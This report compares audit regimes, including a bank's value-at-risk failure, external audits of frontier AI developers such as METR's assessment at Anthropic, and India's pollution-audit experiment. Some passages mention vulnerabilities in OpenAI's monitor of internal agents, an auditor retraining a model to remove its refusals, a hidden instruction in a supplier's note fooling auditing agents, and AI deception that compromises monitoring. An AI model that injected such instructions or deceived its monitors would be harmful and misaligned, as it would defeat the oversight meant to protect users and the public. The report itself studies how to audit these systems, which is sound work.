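The best-known failure under the 2011 guidance happened within a year of its publication. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, which held a huge position in credit derivatives, adopted a new value-at-risk model. Value-at-risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a bad period. If the one-day value-at-risk is $100 million at the 95% level, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20.

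The new model made the portfolio look much safer. The old one put the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter at $129 million, almost twice the new figure. The new model relied on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them. *Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013), citing the bank's own investigation, reported that an error in one formula lowered the value-at-risk.

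The formula was meant to calculate the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values. Instead, it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so it halved every change and made the market look less volatile than it was. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave a relative change of 20% (1 divided by 5) instead of 40% (1 divided by 2.5). The two models also used different methods, so the error may not explain the whole gap between their results.

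A back-test might have revealed a problem of this size. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a halved 95% value-at-risk on about 21% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 days in 60 trading days instead of three. Real losses tend to come in clusters, so a back-test could still have missed the fault during a few calm weeks.

The 2011 guidance had already warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, used value-at-risk as its example of back-testing, and noted that users rarely challenge convenient results. But at JPMorgan, the employee who operated the model reported to its creator, and staff treated an early error as a one-off. The bank went back to the old model only after the losses had mounted. SR 26-2 drops the warning about spreadsheets and does not count "simple arithmetic calculations" in them as models. JPMorgan's model would still count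 because it applied statistical theory, although the error was in a division, which is simple arithmetic.

The trades lost at least $6.2 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), a bipartisan report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), faulted the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. It also found that the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators. Regulators later imposed about $1 billion in penalties, including $300 million from the OCC.

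The faulty model was only part of the problem. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the traders had "ignored limits on risk-taking", so a correct value-at-risk figure might not have stopped them. Still, internal checks and the outside supervisor both failed at one of the country's most closely watched banks.

We can't infer from one case how often validation fails. Banks generally keep validation reports confidential, and examiners' findings are confidential too, so the public hears about disasters but not about faults fixed in time. The agencies say that supervisory experience and industry feedback informed the 2026 revision, but the OCC's bulletin gives no figures on what validation costs or how many errors it catches, so the case for the system rests mostly on its design.

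### What other fields could copy

Several parts of the design would work outside banking. Any employer or government department could list its models, rank them, set acceptable error rates in advance and give someone the power to stop a faulty one. The treatment of purchased software would also transfer well. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to ask vendors for test results and known limitations, and to validate their own use of a product even if the vendor kept the code secret. A bank can do this by varying the inputs, comparing the product with alternatives and tracking its own results, and an employer could do much the same with hiring software.

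Outcomes analysis is harder to copy outside banking. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, and it loses money if it predicted badly. An employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a benefits office may not discover that it wrongly refused someone unless that person appeals. These organisations would have to collect extra evidence, for example by having experienced staff review a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's output.

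The bigger obstacle is that materiality mostly measures a model's importance to the bank. Suppose the $50 billion bank also offers emergency loans of $500, and its model wrongly rejects 2,000 reliable applicants. If the bank would have earned $50 on each loan, it loses $100,000, half as much as in the staffing example. The bank could reasonably rank the model as immaterial, although some of the applicants might miss their rent. US law separately prohibits discrimination in lending, but that may not cover a model that rejects reliable applicants from every group at the same rate.

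A regime meant to protect the public would have to rank models by the harm to the people they affect. The OCC's November framework partly does this. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors it suggests for classifying an AI system include the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. However, the framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, and a conventional model for emergency loans would still come under SR 26-2.

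## External audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly choose their own outside assessors and decide what those assessors may see and publish, whereas the largest US banks have government examiners permanently assigned to them. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let outsiders study its internal data for eleven weeks, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic and five other companies have since promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but their minimum standards for safeguards aren't due until a month after that deadline.

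### Why the target is the whole company

An auditor can learn much of what matters about a hiring tool by testing it and watching how recruiters use it, but a frontier developer creates risks that no test of its released models would reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, would have auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

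Auditors can learn almost nothing about the risk of theft by testing a model's behaviour. Someone who copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that its behaviour depends on, can remove the safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request in tests could therefore still be dangerous if the company's computer security is poor.

Companies also use models internally, including some they never release, and these models may have access to code and systems that customers can't reach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026, according to a summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that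 affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An auditor who tested only the public version of ChatGPT could not have found these vulnerabilities.

Looking at the whole company can also reveal computing power that the developer can't account for. The developer may just keep poor records, or it may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Auditors also need to know who can stop a release and what happens to staff who try, because this helps them decide how far to trust the company's other statements.

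The drawback of a company-wide audit is that "the company manages its risks well" is as vague a criterion as "the system should be fair". An auditor could end up mostly reading policies, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier does. The auditor therefore has to break the audit into specific claims, such as "the safety team approved every release this year", and say how thoroughly they checked each one.

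### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls its four levels of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Tests | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Standard tests for dangerous abilities, limited attempts to defeat safeguards | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
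| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests, comparing policy with practice | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
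| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, unannounced inspections | Checks by several independent teams, testing chips for tampering | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company claims it never starts a large training run without its safety team's approval. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy and asks a manager whether staff follow it. An AAL-2 auditor picks some past runs and looks for the approvals, but can't pick a run the company left off the list. At AAL-3, the auditor adds up all the computing power the company used and matches it to known runs, so a large secret run would show up as unaccounted-for computing power. At AAL-4, auditors allow for the possibility that the company faked the records, and also inspect the hardware.

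The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best available. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. AAL-1 was the highest level in practice in January 2026. The proposal estimated that AAL-3 could be reached in early 2027 at the soonest and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only if significant investment began quickly.

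These risk tiers depend on how a developer compares with its rivals, so a model that needed an audit last year could need none this year because competitors have overtaken it, even though it can do as much harm as before. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it would require agreement on how to measure those abilities.

The proposal would keep an audit's conclusions up to date by reviewing different things at different intervals. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as governance, once or twice a year, and releases and incidents when they happen. Software would monitor the behaviour of live systems continuously. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, and would lapse if they changed.

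Several of the proposal's co-authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. The levels are still useful because they make it harder to present a three-week test as an assessment of a whole company.

### What each kind of access can show

Auditors with black-box access can only send a model queries and read its answers. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refuses them all. The auditor can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of this kind. If attackers sent 2 million such requests a month, up to 2,000 could still succeed. This limit on the rate doesn't apply to cleverer requests that the auditor didn't think of.

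Short checks of this type also tend to rely on what the company reports. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and read its visible reasoning for ten business days. But METR relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text.

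Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model. With white-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal activity, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards.

White-box access also helps auditors tell whether a model lacks a capability or has been trained not to show it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious could be refusing for either reason. An auditor with the weights can briefly retrain the model to stop it refusing, and then ask again. If the model now gives a good answer, someone who stole the weights could get the same answer. A company can instead supply a version without refusal training, but then the auditor has to trust that the two versions are otherwise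 the same.

The main objection to sharing weights is that auditors could leak them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing methods from corporate mergers, where a small team studies sensitive files in a controlled room and takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Secure software for remote testing also exists, but one system that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried had handled only small models not in commercial use.

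Even with full access to the weights, an auditor could not tell how the company trained the model, what its own tests found or whether managers ignored a warning. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, data and internal findings "outside-the-box" access. Such access can reveal problems without any testing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

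The documents a developer gives its reviewers may be wrong or incomplete. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are true. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

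A reviewer who can see both the public and private versions of a document can judge whether the redactions hide anything important. METR had both versions when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A later case shows why this access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was technically consistent with all this, but "about two" would have been more informative.

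### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest public example of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps build its successor, a company's abilities could outgrow its safeguards before outsiders notice.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not request or receive access to test those models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

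Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence came mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

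That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

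In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the company had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is much harder to sustain when the unreleased models are included, which supports auditing the company as well as its products.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. This guess is less certain than the estimate of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

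Most of this is measurement, without a criterion that Anthropic could pass or fail. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit because it compares the evaluators' findings with Anthropic's own safety policy. The evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's influence is unclear.

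The assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and in access to staff and records. But METR examined one question instead of the company's safety as a whole, and did not run its own tests on the unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. METR disclosed the change, so readers can at least draw their own conclusions.

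### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks.

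*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most worrying findings, and readers have to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, since a method for building AI faster could be dangerous if a rival had it. But such a method would also be commercially valuable, so the same redactions protect Anthropic's business. An outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

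A company can share an audit report with selected readers without publishing it in full. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version. Either approach would let someone outside both METR and Anthropic check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing that evidence to competitors.

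### An auditor by December, standards by January

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a voluntary commitment to bring in external auditors or evaluators but gives no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

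By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The companies will hire auditors before deciding what the auditors should check. An auditor can't estimate the work properly without knowing the standards, and might agree to a fee that covers only a light check. A company could also ask its new auditor to help write the standards, in which case the auditor would later be judging its own work.

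One advantage of this order, though, is that an experienced auditor could warn a company that a draft standard is untestable while the company can still change it. If a draft only required a model to be "robust against misuse", for example, the auditor could ask how many successful attacks would count as a failure. To stay independent, the auditor could comment in writing and leave the drafting to the company.

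Who writes the standards probably matters more than the order of the dates. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets, and a company with lax standards could get a better report than a safer company with strict ones. Auditors of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act had a similar problem when they judged services against the services' own benchmarks.

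The auditors also don't have to finish by any set date. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the deadline even if the report takes two years. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, so if one has just started, board committees meeting in January can't have its results and might, at best, have those of a quick check of a single model.

It may also be too early for standards like those financial auditors use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure this risk. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outsiders to investigate the risk as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to benefit from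 hiring a friendly one.

Cotra seems right about the largest questions, such as whether an AI system would try to escape human control. But auditors can already verify many narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the pre-release tests it promised. The January standards could start with these narrower claims.

### Who counts as qualified and independent?

Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

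Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain business if developers had to use accredited firms, but the gap is real. Desai also accepts that firms like Schellman can't do everything. A full audit needs both assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should be experts in assessing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

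Auditors would find it difficult to be financially independent because there are so few clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites limits from other fields under which a single client should supply no more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other clients, each would supply about 17%. A large accounting firm would easily stay below the limit, but might have less of the technical skill needed. The proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the auditee, and would make them compulsory from AAL-3.

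METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, apart from free use of its models. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

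METR rejected the reasoning in the February report and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August one, which suggests that it will criticise a company that gives it access, but other evaluators might not. The experts who understand these models best often hold equity in the companies that make them or could go to work there, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small pool of potential auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which recent employees of AI companies can advise on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit.

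### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. A developer that uses no third-party assessors can comply by disclosing this, although the disclosure might embarrass the company.

Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is much closer to the arrangement at the largest banks.

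The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding than California's law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. A shortage of auditors would therefore reduce outside testing.

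## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Employers in New York, large platforms in the EU and frontier AI developers all choose and pay their own auditors. Many people suspect that this makes auditors lenient, but it is hard to prove without randomly assigning some auditees to a different arrangement. The best experiment of this kind tested pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator and found that auditors reported far more honestly when factories could neither choose nor pay them.

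### The ordinary system and the reform

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired a private firm to do it. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

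The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly selected 233 of them to follow new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges had no stake in the result because they never audited plants of this class.

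In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

At the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The study's estimates imply the following shares of readings above the legal limit:

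| Source of the reading | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Re-measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the ordinary system, the false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the re-measurements fell in that range.

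In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm tended to report more violations at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that had hired it, so the improvement wasn't due to the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the measured fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too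 small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. When its own inspectors found a plant exceeding the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

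Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. They warn that the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions and that the cost estimate is incomplete.

### A bundle that the experiment can't take apart

Plants got the whole package or none of it, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment would work alone, or how much of the effect came from higher pay.

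The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-measurement can skip the work and keep the money. With re-measurement alone, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, because the factory picks next year's auditor. And if an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests, the auditor has a reason to make up the results.

The best evidence on any single part of the new system concerns bonuses for accuracy. When the bonuses began at the start of 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

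The study also provides little evidence about the effect of auditor rotation, because the three-year limit applied to both groups, but it shows that false reporting was widespread despite the limit. A factory that must change auditors but may choose the next one can look for someone just as lenient. Similarly, X could predict that its new auditor would withhold judgement where the old one had been critical.

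### What Gujarat and India did next

Gujarat adopted much of the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so that officials can't influence the choice either, and according to J-PAL the factory pays a fixed fee. 3ie, which helped fund the study, adds that academic experts recheck the auditors' work. Neither account mentions accuracy bonuses or gives figures on false reports since 2015. The expansion shows that a regulator can run such a system, but it isn't a replication of the experiment. The original researchers warned that the effect could fade, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with auditors.

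India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that call for random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lets auditors accept audits assigned by the project's developer, so the old arrangement may survive. If an official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this and points out that nobody has to publish the audit reports. In December 2025 the ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits weighted by risk.

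### Could a second auditor re-test an algorithm?

Re-measuring a chimney's emissions is simple but imprecise, because they change from day to day. Software could be easier to re-test. If the owner keeps an exact copy, a second auditor can give it the same inputs months later and should get the same outputs, apart from any randomness in the software.

Auditors often can't repeat a test on a hosted AI model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers update models during an evaluation, or switch to weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. Evaluators also often don't document their exact prompts and settings. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", which might at least show a second auditor that the model had changed.

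A regulator could arrange re-tests of hiring software roughly as follows. Before the audit, the owner deposits a copy of the software, its settings and the full log of applicants with a custodian. The first auditor files its calculation, the records it used and its reasons for leaving out any records. The regulator then picks a fifth of the audits at random, and a second firm that doesn't compete with the first for clients repeats the calculation.

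The second firm should also draw its own sample from the full log. Repeating the calculation on the first auditor's records would expose invented numbers, but not an auditor who had picked only favourable rows. The log may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a tool that recorded web pages but stopped reading at about 8 megabytes. A digital signature could prove that nobody had altered such a record, even though the record covered only part of the page. They want each important record to state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

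For software with random outputs, the two auditors need an agreed margin of error. Suppose the first auditor reports that a chatbot refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests. If nothing has changed, a second auditor who sends 500 similar requests should usually get a result within about two percentage points of 98%. A result of 90% would need an explanation, such as a different version, harder requests or a false report.

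Re-testing also needs a numerical result to compare. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether a platform had adequately assessed its risks to elections. Re-testing can't correct a bad criterion either, since a second auditor would have confirmed that the hospital software predicted spending accurately.

The number of auditees also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to compare auditors' accuracy. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, a 20% sample would be about one re-test a year. Re-testing part of every audit would make more sense.

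### Other ways to pay

The experiment's central pool came from money raised for the study, so it didn't test whether factories would accept a levy. A regulator has several other options:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee chooses the auditor and pays in advance | A bad report can't cost the auditor this year's fee | The auditor still wants next year's contract |
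| Regulator assigns the auditor, auditee pays a fixed fee | The auditee can't shop for a lenient or cheap auditor | A fee set too low encourages skimped work |
| Regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a levy | The auditee and auditor also have no direct payment between them | Firms with simple systems may subsidise complex audits |
| Investors or insurers choose and pay | The payer loses money if the report is wrong | Their losses may differ from the public's, and they may keep the report private |

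Credit rating agencies have tried the first and last of these. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required that agencies be paid upfront. Duflo and colleagues also cite research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

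*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends some milder safeguards, such as standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors' work. These steps seem worthwhile, but if the company still picks its auditor, they leave in place the main incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed.

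For most algorithm audits, the best starting point seems to be for a regulator to assign the auditor, with a fee fixed in advance. Gujarat now does something close to this across the state, and the regulator doesn't have to fund each audit. The fee should rise with the system's complexity and possible harm, since a flat rate would underpay the most important audits.

### Grading independence on three scales

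An auditor whom the auditee neither chose nor paid can still lack independence in other ways, especially if the auditor uses AI. The scheme for audits of AI agents that Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed in September 2026, in which the lowest score is the overall grade, therefore has three separate scales:

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | Another team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation paid by the auditee | An auditor appointed and paid by a third party |
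| Shared technology | Same AI model and tools | Different model version, some shared tools | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence | The system's own account | Logs the provider could alter | Signed records that reveal later changes | Records also protected against fabrication at the start |

If a provider won't disclose what its system is built on, the second score can't exceed 1.

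One example is an AI agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries. The internal audit team checks this agent with a second one, which runs on the same family of models and reads the provider's logs. The audit scores 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. The low grade seems fair even for a real audit team, because a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fools the first agent could easily fool the second. Someone who can rewrite the logs could also hide the evidence from both.

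An outside firm that is paid by the company and uses another vendor's model, a simple rule-based check and protected records would score 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2. Only a change in who appoints and pays the auditor could raise the overall grade to 3.

Gujarat's reform moved auditors from 2 to 3 on the first scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor at 2 reports 90% of the faults it catches and that one at 3 reports all of them. In Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported about 35 readings above the limit for every 100 that the re-measurements found, compared with 86 under the reform. These figures aren't directly comparable with the assumed percentages, since some Gujarat auditors probably never took the measurements. But they suggest that 90% could be much too generous for an auditor whose client can replace it. The proposal describes its percentages as assumptions,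 and its scales are more useful for spotting a weakness than for predicting how many faults an audit will find.

### The case for letting auditees choose

A company may know better than a regulator which auditor has the right skills. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because the certified audit firms all took similar measurements, but an expert on biological weapons may be a poor choice to audit a company's computer security. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated business, and Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases.

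Speed is another concern, because a developer about to release a model may have only weeks for outside testing and can't wait for a regulator to find an auditor. Each change of auditor also exposes a company's secrets to more people.

Competition can sometimes reward honesty as well. A companion study found some evidence that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the ordinary system. But the amount of false reporting shows that this incentive was too weak to prevent the problem.

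A regulator could meet most of these objections without letting companies choose their own auditors again. It could approve several auditors for each speciality, vet their security in advance and assign one at random to each company for three years, before any release is due. The company could object to a conflict of interest, with reasons, but couldn't dismiss the auditor over a bad report. Where only one or two firms have the necessary skills, random assignment would achieve little, and the regulator would have to rely more on re-testing.

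## What the cases share and what a risk-tiered audit regime would need

The seven regimes differ in almost every respect, but none of them sets a maximum error rate for the systems it covers.

| Regime | What triggers scrutiny | Tiers | Criteria | Who checks | What they may see | What is public | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | A score that dominates a hiring decision | None | Impact ratio, no pass mark | Auditor the employer hires | Applicant records, often with gaps | Results for each group | Nothing, unless another law applies |
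| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | Top tier by size | Legal duties, often measured by the platform's own benchmarks | Auditor the platform hires | Data, staff, premises, test systems | Report without confidential parts | Platform must respond; Commission can fine it |
| US DNA software standard | Plan to use the software in casework | None | Four properties, no pass mark | The laboratory | Its own test results | Whatever the laboratory chooses | Laboratory decides; a court may exclude evidence |
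| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use or a regulated product | By use | Broad legal requirements; most standards unfinished | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Documents, data, test results | Database entry | Provider may not sell the system |
| Canada's directive | Making or supporting an official decision | Four levels by score | Procedures for each level | The department, plus peer reviewers from Level II | Documents, and the model "where possible" | Questionnaire answers, review or summary | Department responds |
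| US bank guidance | Use of a complex quantitative model | Bank's own ranking | Bank's own error limits | Bank staff, then government examiners | Nearly everything except some vendors' code | Almost nothing | Bank can restrict the model; examiners can act on unsafe practices |
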